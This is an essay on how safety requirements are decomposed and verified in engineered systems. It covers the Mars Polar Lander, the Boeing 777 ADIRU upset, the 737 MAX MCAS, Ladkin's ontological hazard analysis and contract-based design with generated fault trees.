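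Different wording might not have saved the aircraft. The commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident, and listed the design of the braking systems among the things that affected the crew's actions. The crew had landed too fast and too far along the runway, and could still have abandoned the landing. But the aircraft slowed at an average of about 2.1 metres per second squared. At that rate, an aircraft braking from first contact at 170 knots would have needed about 1,820 of the 2,030 metres available. The margin is small, and water and the remaining lift would probably have made early braking less effective. The nine seconds may well have been decisive, but the calculation is too rough to prove it.

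The commission recommended that the manufacturer study an emergency control for using spoilers and reversers regardless of these conditions. Such a control would bring back some of the danger the lock was meant to prevent.

### The sentence missing from the Mars Polar Lander's software requirements

NASA lost contact with the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, the day it was due to land. The JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concluded that the software had probably shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. As at Warsaw, the software had to work out from sensors on the legs whether the craft had landed.

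Each of the three legs had a magnetic sensor that produced a signal when the leg touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so a signal from any one leg was enough. But the legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt tended to produce a brief false signal. The JPL Special Review Board compared the system requirements with the software requirements that engineers had written from them. In paraphrase, they were:

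| System requirements | Software requirements |
|---|---|
| Read the sensors 100 times a second, starting before the lander enters the atmosphere | Check the sensors 100 times a second during entry, descent and landing, whether or not the software may yet declare a touchdown |
| Do not begin to use the data until 12 metres above the surface (later 40 metres) | *Nothing corresponds to this* |
| Test each sensor before using its data, and ignore any that seems to have failed | When touchdown detection is switched on, mark a sensor as bad if it shows touchdown twice in a row |
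| Decide that the lander has touched down after two successive signals from one sensor | Declare a landing after two successive signals from any good sensor |

The missing sentence said that use of the data "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface". The board thinks its absence may have led to the error in the program, which would have worked as follows:

1. A leg unfolds, and its sensor shows touchdown for two successive readings. The software stores the result "touchdown".
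2. The false signal ends, but nothing resets the stored result.
3. At 40 metres the software tests the sensor. The sensor now correctly shows no touchdown, so it passes as healthy.
4. The software has a stored touchdown, a healthy sensor and permission to act, so it turns the engines off.

The lander would then have fallen to the surface, hitting it at more than 20 metres per second by the board's higher estimate. The engineers on the next lander, planned for 2001, fixed the program with one line that resets the stored result.

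The faulty program respected the height limit in one sense, since it would not shut down the engines above 40 metres. But "do not use the data until 40 metres" can mean either that the software must not act before then or that nothing it measured before then may count. These readings are equivalent for a program that keeps no memory of earlier measurements, but this one did, so a programmer could have misread the sentence even if it had reached the software requirements. The board says that a test of the requirement could have caught the error. Nobody ran one, because testers wrote their tests from the software requirements, which omitted it.

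The board states that the false-signal behaviour "was understood", but it also found that the software designers and systems engineers were not aware of it. A test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signal from a leg as it unfolded. Two weeks later engineers reviewed the touchdown code line by line without considering that signal, and the engineer responsible for the sensors was not present. The system requirements dated from September 1996, nine months before the test, so whoever wrote the height limit had possible transient signals in mind but could not have described the test results. This supports the view of Hawkins and colleagues that the top requirement cannot contain everything. It also shows that someone has to return to the requirement once the details are known, and nobody did so here. The board suggests that a systems engineer who heard about the false signals might have thought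 that the height limit already dealt with them.

The team had another chance to catch the error in June 1998, when it unfolded the legs with the touchdown software running, but a mistake in a wiring drawing kept the sensors' signals from reaching the software. Technicians corrected the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to confirm that the sensors worked, but did not unfold the legs again. The software also passed a test with a sensor stuck on, which gave the engineers some confidence in it. The error was finally discovered on the 2001 lander, when a test engineer pressed a touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down later in the test.

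The explanation for the loss is probable rather than confirmed, because the lander sent no telemetry during its descent. The best evidence comes from two tests of the 2001 lander's legs, which the board reports were done in a vacuum at temperatures like those on Mars. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds, so a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce two successive readings, and one shorter than 10 never would. The longest signal was 26.5 milliseconds in the first test and 25 in the second, so both would have caused an early shutdown. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* records that the board found this evidence compelling but could not rule out other causes. It lists six, including micrometeoroid damage to the heat shield and a landing site that the craft could not survive. The programming error is not in doubt, but it is uncertain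 whether the lander was still working when it reached 40 metres.

The two cases call for different checks. A reviewer could have noticed the lander's missing sentence by comparing its two sets of requirements line by line. At Warsaw, the detailed condition clearly came from "on the ground", so a reviewer would have had to ask whether an aircraft could be on the ground without meeting that condition.

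### How often requirements are at fault

Engineers retell these two cases because they are so clear, but the cases do not show how common the problem is. One of the best-known sources on how common it is is Lutz (1993), *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, a study of software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz examined the errors with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, 87 from Voyager and 122 from Galileo. For each one, she identified the fault in the program, the human mistake that led to it, and the weakness in the development process that made the mistake more likely.

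The faults fell into four main categories. In a behavioural fault, the software has a function but performs it incorrectly. Behavioural faults made up 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo. In an operating fault, a necessary operation is missing, often a check that incoming data are reasonable. A conditional fault is usually a wrong value for a limit or condition, and 73% of the conditional faults were safety-related. An interface fault is an incorrect interaction with another part of the system.

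The main cause of behavioural, operating and conditional faults was that people failed to recognise or understand a requirement. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind involved a missing requirement. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between software developers and systems engineers, and rarely from poor communication within a team. Errors that did not affect safety more often began in the design phase.

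The Mars Polar Lander fits these findings closely. Lutz had found that undocumented hardware behaviour and poor communication between hardware and software teams contributed to interface faults. She recommended that requirements include checks on input data, and that projects "modularize responsibility" but not communication. The lander's mechanical engineers and programmers had divided the responsibility, but the leg test results did not reach the programmers.

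The percentages may not hold elsewhere, because both spacecraft were NASA projects and the sample contains errors that testers caught, which may differ from those that survive until a mission. Rae (2015), citing Lutz's paper in *Analyses of root causes*, a message to a system safety mailing list, argues that we can determine only which cause people blame most often, not which is most common. For the lander, an investigator could blame the programmer who did not reset the stored value, the engineer who left a sentence out of the software requirements, or the people who did not pass on the test results. Lutz's method is designed to trace program errors back to earlier mistakes, so it will tend to attribute more errors to requirements than a method that stops at the code.

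Later work suggests that better initial requirements would solve only part of the problem. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski report that engineers of spacecraft and other complicated systems keep discovering requirements after the system is in use. Some are new, and others are existing requirements that somebody had misunderstood.

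## Design decisions that create new hazards

Engineers who decompose a requirement start from what the system should do. They can carry all of it into the detailed design correctly and still build a system that also does things nobody asked for. The fourth principle of Hawkins and colleagues addresses this problem: "Hazardous behaviour of the software shall be identified and mitigated." They attribute such behaviour either to design decisions with unforeseen side effects or to mistakes made during development. In the first Gulf War, for example, a Patriot missile battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 soldiers, partly because the battery's software lost precision when it converted a number.

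The principle covers only errors that could be dangerous, so that engineers can focus on them. Hawkins and colleagues concede that developers cannot realistically trace every error to a hazard. They accept good general practice instead, provided that experience links the type of error to past incidents.

### A failed sensor that came back into use

On 1 August 2005 a Boeing 777 was climbing through about 36,500 feet on its way from Perth to Kuala Lumpur when its nose rose to 18 degrees. It climbed to about 41,000 feet while its speed fell from 270 knots to 158. The displays showed it close to both its maximum speed and a stall. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, and the crew flew back to Perth by hand after checking their speed and height with air traffic control.

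The aircraft had reacted to false measurements of its own acceleration. These came from the air data inertial reference unit, which has six accelerometers and six gyroscopes and can keep working when some of them fail. ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), the official Australian investigation, gives the sequence:

1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed. Most failed accelerometers put out zero, but this one put out high values. The unit stopped using it.
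2. The unit restarted, as it did whenever someone shut down the aircraft's electrical system. A maintenance computer held a record of the failure, but the unit's software did not check that record on starting, and it no longer treated accelerometer 5 as failed.
3. In August 2005, accelerometer 6 failed. The software excluded it and let accelerometer 5 back in.

The aircraft had flown for four years with a failed sensor because the design allowed it to. Boeing told the ATSB that airlines decided when to replace a unit in this condition for economic reasons, not safety reasons. Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, describe how software that tolerates faults can hide a first failure from the crew, leaving the aircraft exposed to a second if nobody repairs the first.

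Hawkins and colleagues use this incident as their example of an unforeseen side effect of design. The ATSB calls it a latent software error, which sounds more like the second source. Both descriptions fit. The unit's fault detection was meant to let only data from working sensors reach the outputs, so in one sense this was a software error. But a restart between two failures was dangerous only because the designers had chosen to keep units with failed sensors in service. An engineer who decomposed "supply correct accelerations" would have had no reason to mention restarts. The testers worked from the original requirements, and none of their tests combined a high false reading, a restart and a second failure.

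The software error was present in every version, but in version 3 other functions suppressed its effect. The developers revised those functions for version 4, released in December 1998, to make units easier to repair in the workshop. The error could then take effect, although nobody had changed the faulty part. An Airbus A320 upset that slightly injured 22 people in October 2025 may be a similar case. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) reports a suspicion that a software update had made the aircraft vulnerable to cosmic radiation.

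The list of hazards for the 777 probably included the dangerous state, but Boeing's engineers wrongly concluded that nothing could cause it. They had considered that the unit might send out anomalous values, and had added a function to the flight computer that compared the unit's accelerations with those from an independent backup and limited the effect of such values. Analysis and testing then indicated that these values could not occur.

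Boeing kept the moderating function anyway, and the ATSB credits it with preventing a more severe upset. The 777 crew's handbook had no checklist for unreliable airspeed, although Boeing's other aircraft had one, because the 777's redundant sensors were supposed to make the problem impossible. Boeing added a checklist in December 2006.

### Ladkin's method, one level at a time

If design decisions create dangers, the search for dangers has to continue as the design grows. Ladkin's approach of starting from a very simple description and refining it in small steps became a full procedure called ontological hazard analysis. Ladkin (2010), in *OHA-Beispiel*, works through its first stage for a car's communications bus, the shared wiring over which sensors, controllers, brakes and steering exchange messages. Each device connects to the bus through a network interface controller. The procedure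 runs as follows:

1. **Fix a vocabulary.** The analyst lists the types of object, their properties and the relations between them. Ladkin starts with three objects: the bus, the interface controllers and the messages. A message has content, a size and a deadline. A controller can be attached to the bus, and can be sending or receiving a message.
2. **List deviations.** The analyst combines each term with the guide words of HAZOP, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late", and asks whether the result means anything and could be dangerous. "Less content" means that part of a message has gone missing. "Reverse size" means nothing much.
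3. **Define terms.** Where the existing vocabulary can express a danger, the analyst writes a definition, which Ladkin calls a meaning postulate.
4. **Record what is left over.** This includes any assumptions and any new words that the analyst needs but cannot yet define.
5. **Refine and repeat.** The analyst picks one danger, or a few related ones, and adds the objects and properties needed to explain it. The new terms go through the same steps.

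The definition of a lost message shows the precision this requires:

Lost(message) ⇔ Sent(message) and not Received(message, intended receiver) and not On(message, bus)

Without the last clause, every message still travelling along the wire would count as lost. Some hazards can only be defined at a later level of the design. Ladkin cannot define "outside its time interval" at the first level, because the timing information is inside the message and the message has no internal structure at that level.

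*Case Study, Continued*, a later version of the example, takes "lost message" as the danger to refine. It divides messages into packets and adds checksums, numbers calculated from the contents that let a receiver detect changes. It also considers two ways of sharing the bus. Under an event-triggered protocol, a controller listens and transmits if the bus seems quiet, so two controllers can start almost together and garble each other's packets. Under a round-robin protocol, each controller has its own time slot, and packets cannot collide as long as the clocks agree. The definition of a lost packet then leads to this:

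Lost(packet) ⇒ the bus is damaged, or there was an undetected collision, or the checksum is invalid, or the receiver is faulty

An undetected collision could not have been named as a hazard at the first level, because nobody had chosen how the controllers would share the bus. The round-robin design removes this hazard but introduces another, because a message may arrive partly or wholly outside its slot. The analysis adds undetected collisions to the list of hazards for further work. For the bus as a whole, though, a collision is a new cause of a lost message, which was already on the list.

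### What the car-bus figures measure

An earlier study of the same kind of bus, reported in *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components* by Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin, quantified this growth. Stuphorn started with 14 elements: three objects, ten properties and one relation. Applying 13 guide words to each element gave 182 possible deviations. He discarded those that made no sense and kept 59.

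He then wrote the deviations in a semi-formal notation. "Information is reversely transmitted", for instance, became

Output(controller) = INVERSE(Input(controller))

In this form it is easier to see when two deviations are the same thing in different words, or when the vocabulary lacks a word. For example, one deviation in the study is that the network has no shielding, and shielding is not among the original 14 elements. For each deviation, Stuphorn drew a small diagram of possible causes, with one to eleven nodes. Shielding might be absent because the designers omitted it, something outside the system removed it, or it failed by itself. The words needed to describe the causes then went into the next vocabulary.

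| | First iteration | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elements in the vocabulary | 14 | 39 | 54 |
| Share of deviations it could express | 32.2% | 84.25% | 95.03% |

The last figure means that the vocabulary could express 95% of the deviations Stuphorn had already identified, not that the analysis had found 95% of the hazards. The 32.2% in the first column matches 19 of the 59 meaningful deviations. A deviation he had not thought of is missing from both the numerator and the denominator, so the share could reach 100% with a serious hazard still undiscovered.

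The rise is also partly a result of the method. Stuphorn and colleagues explain that each refinement is meant to make inexpressible deviations expressible, and adding words to describe particular deviations will normally raise the share that the analyst can describe. The slower growth of the vocabulary, by 25 elements and then by 15, is a little more informative because it suggests that he was running out of things he needed to name, although he could equally have been running out of ideas.

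The study shows that the work is feasible. The students who combined the cause diagrams produced a fault tree of about 150 nodes, an ordinary size in industry, and engineers could then attach probabilities to it. Stuphorn and colleagues say they would not necessarily trust the tree. Because the study covered one system and had one main analyst, nobody can tell how many hazards a second team would have found, or whether ordinary HAZOP would have done as well for the same effort. Ladkin later thought that the analysis would probably have benefited from more people.

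Ladkin's first vocabulary for such a bus has separate relations for sending and receiving, which Stuphorn's lacks, but it omits Stuphorn's term jitter, the variation in how long messages take to arrive. Refining either vocabulary a few times may produce the other's terms, but the two analysts would start with different sets of deviations. Stuphorn and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the first vocabulary well takes skill. In their other published case, on train dispatching, the first language was so small that an analyst could go through every statement in it.

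### Does a missed hazard turn up later?

HAZOP normally depends on a group whose members prompt one another. Ladkin found that, with his procedure, one person could do most of the work and then have colleagues check it. The reason he gives is that a hazard the analyst misses at one stage is "likely to turn up at a later stage", though he adds that he has no theoretical grounds for this observation.

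There are informal reasons to believe him. Every refinement gives the analyst new words to combine with the guide words, and each combination is another chance to notice a hazard. A hazard that is hard to see in an abstract message may be obvious in a packet with a checksum. Defining a term also makes the analyst separate cases that a looser description would combine, such as lost messages and messages in transit.

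But the search does not cover the design evenly, because the analyst chooses the next refinement by picking hazards from the existing list. A hazard missing from the list will turn up only if it happens to be close to something else the analyst is examining. The observation may also be biased, because Ladkin could count only the missed hazards that turned up later.

Ladkin's own example contains a possible exception. He notes early on that a receiver might get a message that nobody sent, perhaps a duplicate of a real one, and the guide word "other than" later suggests such a "phantom" again. Yet his final table of ten dangers (eight, according to the text) has no entry for it, although a phantom command to brake hard on a motorway would plainly be dangerous. The entry for a faulty interface controller covers phantoms that a controller creates, but not those caused by electrical interference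 on the wire. Ladkin leaves such interference for later stages. Phantom messages are not among the nine dangers that *Case Study, Continued* lists as still open after the first refinement.

This may matter little in practice, since random interference would rarely produce a valid checksum. A duplicate of a genuine message would have one, however. *Case Study, Continued* points to an established internet procedure that handles lost packets by resending them. If the first copy arrived and only the acknowledgement was lost, the receiver gets the packet twice. The procedure numbers the packets so that the receiver can discard the extra copy. A designer who borrowed the resending without the numbering would fix the problem of lost packets but introduce the hazard of duplicates.

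The explicit lists make this kind of omission easy to find, because anyone can compare the dangers in Ladkin's discussion with those in his table. But this comparison helps only with dangers that somebody wrote down at least once.

### The 737 MAX and a hazard that changed size

An assessment can also go out of date even if its wording stays the same. On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed soon after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a 737 MAX flown by Ethiopian Airlines also crashed soon after take-off, killing 157 people. In both accidents, a flight control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor gave a false reading.

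NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains why Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX. Boeing found that the MAX's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s, and their casings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wings and the oncoming air). MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the adjustable surface at the tail. It acted only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and it relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor at a time. If the pilot trimmed the aircraft back and the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS acted again after five seconds.

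Boeing first intended MCAS for a middle range of speeds and later extended it to low speeds. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from the official Indonesian investigation, concludes that Boeing also increased the maximum command to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, as quoted by the aviation news site AirInsight.

Boeing's list included the danger throughout. According to the NTSB, the hazard assessment covered MCAS operating without cause up to its "maximum authority", the furthest it could move the stabiliser. Boeing classed this as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". But the maximum authority depended on the design. When Boeing raised the limit, the same wording described a larger movement, so the severity class needed new evidence.

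According to the NTSB, after a decision in March 2016 to revise MCAS for low speeds, Boeing's pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a motion simulator and the hazard classification stayed the same. It is less clear how thorough this re-evaluation was. The aviation site AirlineRatings reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing had not tested the full 2.5 degrees of movement at low speed in a simulator, or repeated false activations. Boeing had told the NTSB that its pilots did assess movement to the maximum. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless the maximum in those tests was an earlier, smaller one.

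They do not conflict about the more important omission, which is that Boeing's testers did not simulate a bad angle-of-attack sensor. The testers moved the stabiliser directly and watched how pilots responded, "regardless of underlying cause". On the accident flights the bad sensor also set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed, as well as the stick shaker, which shakes the control column to warn of a stall. The crews therefore had to recognise a stabiliser problem among several other apparent problems. Boeing had assumed that they would recognise it readily and trim against it at once.

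Boeing's reasoning resembles the sound principle that a safeguard against the dangerous state itself should work whatever caused that state. But the principle holds only if the cause does not also weaken the safeguard. On the MAX, the safeguard was the pilot, and the false reading that activated MCAS also distracted the pilot. On the 777, by contrast, the backup unit had its own accelerometers, which the fault in the main unit did not affect.

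The last two flights of the Lion Air aircraft show how uncertain that safeguard was. On the first, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming nose-down by itself, switched off the electric trim and completed the flight. The next day, with the same fault, a different crew countered the movement more than 20 times in six minutes before the crash, but did not fully counter the last few commands. Although each command could move the trim only a limited amount, the movements added up when the pilots corrected only part of them. The US regulator's later review of the redesigned aircraft listed the single sensor, the repeated commands and the trim authority among its safety issues (FAA, 2022).

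The classification also affected how much analysis Boeing had to do. In the passage AirInsight quotes, KNKT concluded that the "major" class did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously. One faulty sensor was enough to activate MCAS. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would have applied.

The list of hazards did not fail here, and the evidence does not clearly show that the list of causes did. Boeing chose not to simulate the faulty sensor, but its engineers may still have thought of one. The stabiliser safety assessment that NTSB reviewed left out the extra alerts, so the severity was wrong. A team could confirm that both lists are complete and still build too little protection.

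Part of the problem was that some people who needed to know about the design change did not hear of it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing had not consistently updated the hazard and safety assessments as MCAS evolved, and had not presented MCAS to the regulator as one complete function. The panel recommended more feedback paths during certification. According to a Courthouse News (2020) report on a review by the US Transportation Department's inspector general, government staff involved in flight testing knew about the changes to MCAS, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not.

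## Dividing one safety requirement among several components

At Fox River Grove, the railway guaranteed less warning of a train than the state's engineers were counting on, and nobody had compared the two numbers. In contract-based design, a method from computer science, engineers write down what each part will do and what it needs from everything else, and then check that those needs are met.

### When the parts' contracts add up to the system's

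A *contract* consists of an assumption about a component's surroundings and a guarantee about what the component will do as long as that assumption holds. If the assumption fails, the component can do anything without breaking its contract.

Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues give the example of an airliner's wheel brakes in *Formal Safety Assessment via Contract-Based Design* (2014). The overall system guarantees that the brakes come on whenever the pilot presses a pedal. It assumes that two pedal-position signals agree and that electrical and hydraulic power never fail. It contains three braking systems. The normal one guarantees braking if it has matching pedal signals, electrical power and its own hydraulic supply. The alternate one has a separate hydraulic supply and guarantees braking if the normal one does not brake. The emergency one takes over if neither of the others brakes, and it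 assumes nothing.

Let A and G be the system's assumption and guarantee, and let Kᵢ mean that part i keeps its contract (if its assumption Aᵢ holds, so does its guarantee Gᵢ). The division is correct under two conditions:

1. A and K₁ and … and Kₙ ⇒ G. If the surroundings are as assumed and every part keeps its contract, the system's guarantee holds.
2. A and every K except Kᵢ ⇒ Aᵢ, for each part i. The surroundings and the other parts together provide everything that part i assumes.

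The first condition is requirement sufficiency. The second condition matters most where there are backups. The normal brakes satisfy the first condition on their own, so an engineer who checked only that condition would not notice if the alternate brakes relied on a hydraulic supply that did not exist. At Fox River Grove, the second condition fails because a guarantee of 20 seconds does not satisfy an assumption of 25.

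If engineers write the contracts in a suitable logic, a program can check both conditions. Suppliers can then work separately, since any part that meets its contract is acceptable. The check does not show that the contracts require the right thing. In this example, the formula for G requires only that the brakes come on *eventually*, with no deadline, so brakes that came on after the aircraft had left the runway would satisfy it.

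### Circular assumptions

Suppose two computers control a level crossing's barrier, and each guarantees to output "down" as long as the other outputs "down". If both output "up" from the start, the barrier is up, but neither computer has broken its contract because neither assumption holds. A reviewer who checks only that each assumption has a matching guarantee will miss this problem. The two conditions above rule out this pair of contracts, because a computer can keep its contract without ever outputting "down". Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, warns that reasoning of this kind is "circular and potentially unsound".

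Adding time can make the circular reasoning sound. Suppose each computer outputs "down" at the first step, and guarantees "down" at every later step as long as the other has output "down" at all earlier steps. Then both output "down" at the first step, therefore also at the second, and so on for every step. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) develops contracts whose assumptions and guarantees apply at every time step, and proves that the rules for combining them are sound. The reasoning can also start from something one component achieves on its own, as in a circular rule for systems with random behaviour in *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026).

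The step-by-step argument works for guarantees that something bad never happens, but not for guarantees that something good will happen, because each part can wait for the other. The Warsaw aircraft came close to this. Its spoilers needed weight on the wheels before they could deploy, and the wheels needed the spoilers to remove lift before they could carry that weight.

### A failure budget for two channels

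Suppose a regulator allows a system to fail at most once in 10 million flights. The designers build two channels that do the same job, so the system fails only if both do. If the failures are independent, their probabilities multiply, and each channel may fail with a probability of

p = √(10⁻⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁴

or about 3.2 times in 10,000 flights. Now suppose that a fraction *s* of each channel's failures hit both channels at once, perhaps because of a shared power supply or the same programming mistake. Then

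probability of system failure ≈ *s*p + ((1 − *s*)p)²

| Share of channel failures that hit both | System failures in 10 million flights (limit: 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 0.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 33 |
| 10% | 317 |

At 1%, the shared failures alone occur about 32 times as often as the limit permits, and independent double failures add roughly one more.

Each channel still meets its own requirement, so testing one channel at a time would find nothing wrong. Flying both together might not reveal the problem either. In 100,000 flights, each channel would fail about 32 times, but there would be about a 73% chance of no shared failure. A third channel would not help if the shared failures hit all three. The engineers would have to remove shared causes or make each channel about 32 times as reliable.

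Independence between two channels depends on both of them, so neither channel can guarantee it alone. Whoever divides the requirement has to state independence as a separate requirement and make somebody responsible for showing that it holds.

### Leveson's objection

Leveson doubts that engineers can judge safety part by part. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she calls safety an emergent property, which arises from the way components interact. Engineers can work out a valve's reliability, the probability that it meets its specification under given conditions, but they can't say whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in.

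Her example is an accident at a chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser. The programmers had instructions that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the software should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox when catalyst had already entered the reactor but the computer had only just begun to increase the cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water at its low rate, so the reactor overheated and its contents escaped through a relief valve into the atmosphere. Every component had worked as specified, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident.

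This shows that components can meet their requirements and still cause an accident if those requirements are wrong, but not that correct requirements were impossible to write. An engineer who had written "cooling must always keep up with the reaction" and tested the first condition against it could have found the case that led to the accident, in which the catalyst had been added, the water flow was low and the controls were frozen. But that engineer would have needed to include the chemistry in the model and ask whether freezing the controls was always safe, which nothing in a specification of the gearbox sensor would have prompted them to do.

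Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, accepts much of this. In his slides *Composition of Critical Properties*, he asks "where's the component that makes an airplane safe?" His example in *Modular Certification* is Concorde's tyres. In normal use, the tyres affect the rest of the aircraft through the loads they carry and the heat they give off after take-off. A disintegrating tyre can also pierce the fuel tanks in the wing, which an engineer would not learn from a description of what tyres are for. Rushby calls the argument compelling and concludes that certifying parts separately is infeasible in its most general form.

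Rushby then defends a narrower version, for software functions that share computers on an aircraft. It depends on *partitioning*, which means that the shared computers and network must stop a faulty program from overwriting another's memory, monopolising the processor or blocking messages. Programs can then affect one another only through the data they exchange, and contracts can cover those data. Rushby also wants contracts for abnormal conditions. For instance, the thrust-reverser software needs an assumption about what the engine controller does after it fails. He grades these guarantees by level, so that engineers can show that a fault at one level never causes a fault at a worse level in a neighbouring component. Otherwise two components could keep making each other's faults worse in a "domino effect".

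Black and Koopman (2009) take a position between the two camps in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*. They define emergent and composable behaviour mathematically and identify special cases in which engineers can divide part of an emergent safety goal. The two camps also recommend similar designs in practice. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, attribute the safety of air traffic control to a deliberate division into sectors and flight phases with few, tightly controlled interactions, which is much like partitioning.

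### What it costs to state every assumption

Contracts can cover interactions only if the engineers state their assumptions fully. Rushby (2011), in *Composing Safe Systems*, shows how a program can help to find them. His example is a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors receive the same input and a checker shuts the pair down if their results differ. He began with no assumptions and used a model checker, a program that searches a model's possible behaviour for violations, to look for wrong results that raised no alarm. Each one exposed a missing assumption, which he added before searching again. He ended with four:

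- Two faulty processors never produce the same wrong result.
- If the distributor, which copies the input to both processors, sends them two different wrong values, two healthy processors do not happen to compute the same result from them.
- If the distributor sends the right value to a faulty processor and a wrong one to a healthy processor, their results differ.
- The distributor never sends the same wrong value to both.

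Rushby had anticipated only the first. He says ordinary model checking would probably miss the second, because analysts usually replace the unknown calculation with a simple one such as x + 1, which never gives the same result for two different inputs. Changing the design so that each processor also passes its input to the checker removes this case. The fourth assumption remains, and it concerns the same kind of shared failure that ruined the two-channel budget.

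The model had a distributor because Rushby put one in, although in a real device it might be just a solder joint. The model had no power supply or clock, which the processors might also share, and he assumed a perfect checker. The search is therefore limited to the terms someone chose to include, as it is with Thomas's context tables. Stating every assumption is about as hard for engineers as listing every cause.

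There are also more ordinary difficulties. The maker of a general-purpose part would need what Rushby calls "unusual prescience" to write assumptions that fit neighbouring parts nobody has designed yet. He proposes calculating the weakest assumptions under which the part still works. Partitioning needs its own hardware and assurance, and on a modern aircraft the configuration data run to many megabytes. Many of the designs that *Assurance of System Safety* (2019) surveys have no contract. Rushby wrote in 2011 that engineers could not generally guarantee critical properties this way, and presented the work as a research agenda.

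His reply is convincing for software behind partitions, because the engineers both list the permitted interactions and enforce the list. It is much weaker for tyres and fuel tanks, because nothing stops a piece of flying rubber from hitting a tank when the diagram shows no interface between them.

### Fault trees generated from contracts

The two conditions assume that every part keeps its contract, but safety engineers also need to know what happens when some do not. In their 2014 paper, Bozzano and colleagues generate the answer from the contracts. Their program gives each component two yes-or-no variables, one for a failure to meet its guarantee and one for a failure of its surroundings to meet its assumption. It then searches for the smallest combinations of failures that would allow the system's guarantee to fail. For the wheel brakes, the result is:

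brakes fail = (normal, alternate and emergency systems all fail) or (the system's assumption fails and the emergency system fails)

The program repeats this for each part that has parts of its own, producing a fault tree with the same structure as the design. Nobody has to list the ways a valve can break, because every relevant one violates the valve's contract. The method therefore covers unforeseen causes too, but only those that violate a contract. If a tyre's contract is to support the aircraft, the tree shows a burst tyre as a loss of support but doesn't show that the burst could puncture a fuel tank.

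Bozzano and colleagues proved that, in their model, the tree includes every combination of failures that can violate the system's guarantee. It may also include some that cannot, but this is safer than omitting a combination that can.

The tree revealed a poorly divided requirement in an earlier published specification of the brakes, which the check on normal operation had missed. Each of two redundant control units had a single guarantee that, within a set time after the pilot pressed the pedal, it would either command braking or declare itself invalid. A unit that broke this guarantee might do neither, so in the resulting tree either unit could cause the system to fail on its own. The researchers split the guarantee into one for braking and one for the validity monitor, and the new tree nearly matched the hand-made one in the aviation guidelines. The split again depends on independence,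 because it helps only if no single fault can both stop a unit from braking and disable its monitor.

### The AIR6110 wheel brake

A year later, researchers from Boeing and the Italian institute Fondazione Bruno Kessler tried these methods on a larger design, the wheel brake in AIR6110. This SAE document describes the brake's development for an imaginary airliner with 300 to 350 passengers. The design goes through four architectures. The first has one hydraulic circuit and one control unit. The second duplicates both, the third combines the two control units into one unit with two channels to save money, and the fourth corrects the third's failure to meet a requirement.

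Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues rebuilt all four as formal models in *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System* (2015). They wrote contracts for the parts, checked the division at each level, added possible faults and generated fault trees.

| | First architecture | Fourth architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Components, counting repeated ones | 100 | 169 |
| Contracts | 121 | 142 |
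| Fault variables | 170 | 261 |

Checking the contracts level by level took 31 seconds for the fourth architecture, while the fastest check of the whole model at once took 159 seconds. For the first architecture, the level-by-level check was far slower, taking 1,428 seconds compared with 38. The team also started 3,150 fault-tree calculations with various restrictions on the faults, and 61 of them exceeded the ten-hour limit.

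The most important result was a flaw involving the accumulator, which stores hydraulic pressure for emergency braking. In the second architecture, the accumulator is downstream of the valve that selects between the two hydraulic circuits, so a fault in it can apply the brakes without a command. AIR6110 reports the problem only for the third architecture, so its cost comparison between the second and third started from a design that was already faulty. The two have the same hydraulics, so a reader who knew about the flaw in one could have inferred it in the other, but the formal check found it without that knowledge. The researchers added a fifth architecture to show that the correction could have come earlier. The safety requirements already covered braking without a command, so the list of hazards was not at fault, but a backup had added a new cause of a hazard already on it.

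The models simplify the system: hydraulic pressure takes whole-number values from 0 to 10, a wheel is either rolling or stopped, and the accumulator never runs out. The analysis therefore could not have detected an accumulator that was too small. According to Bozzano and colleagues, AIR6110 also leaves out important information that it treats as background knowledge, and brake specialists had to supply it. SAE published the document as a worked example for other engineers, so these omissions show how hard it is to state every assumption.

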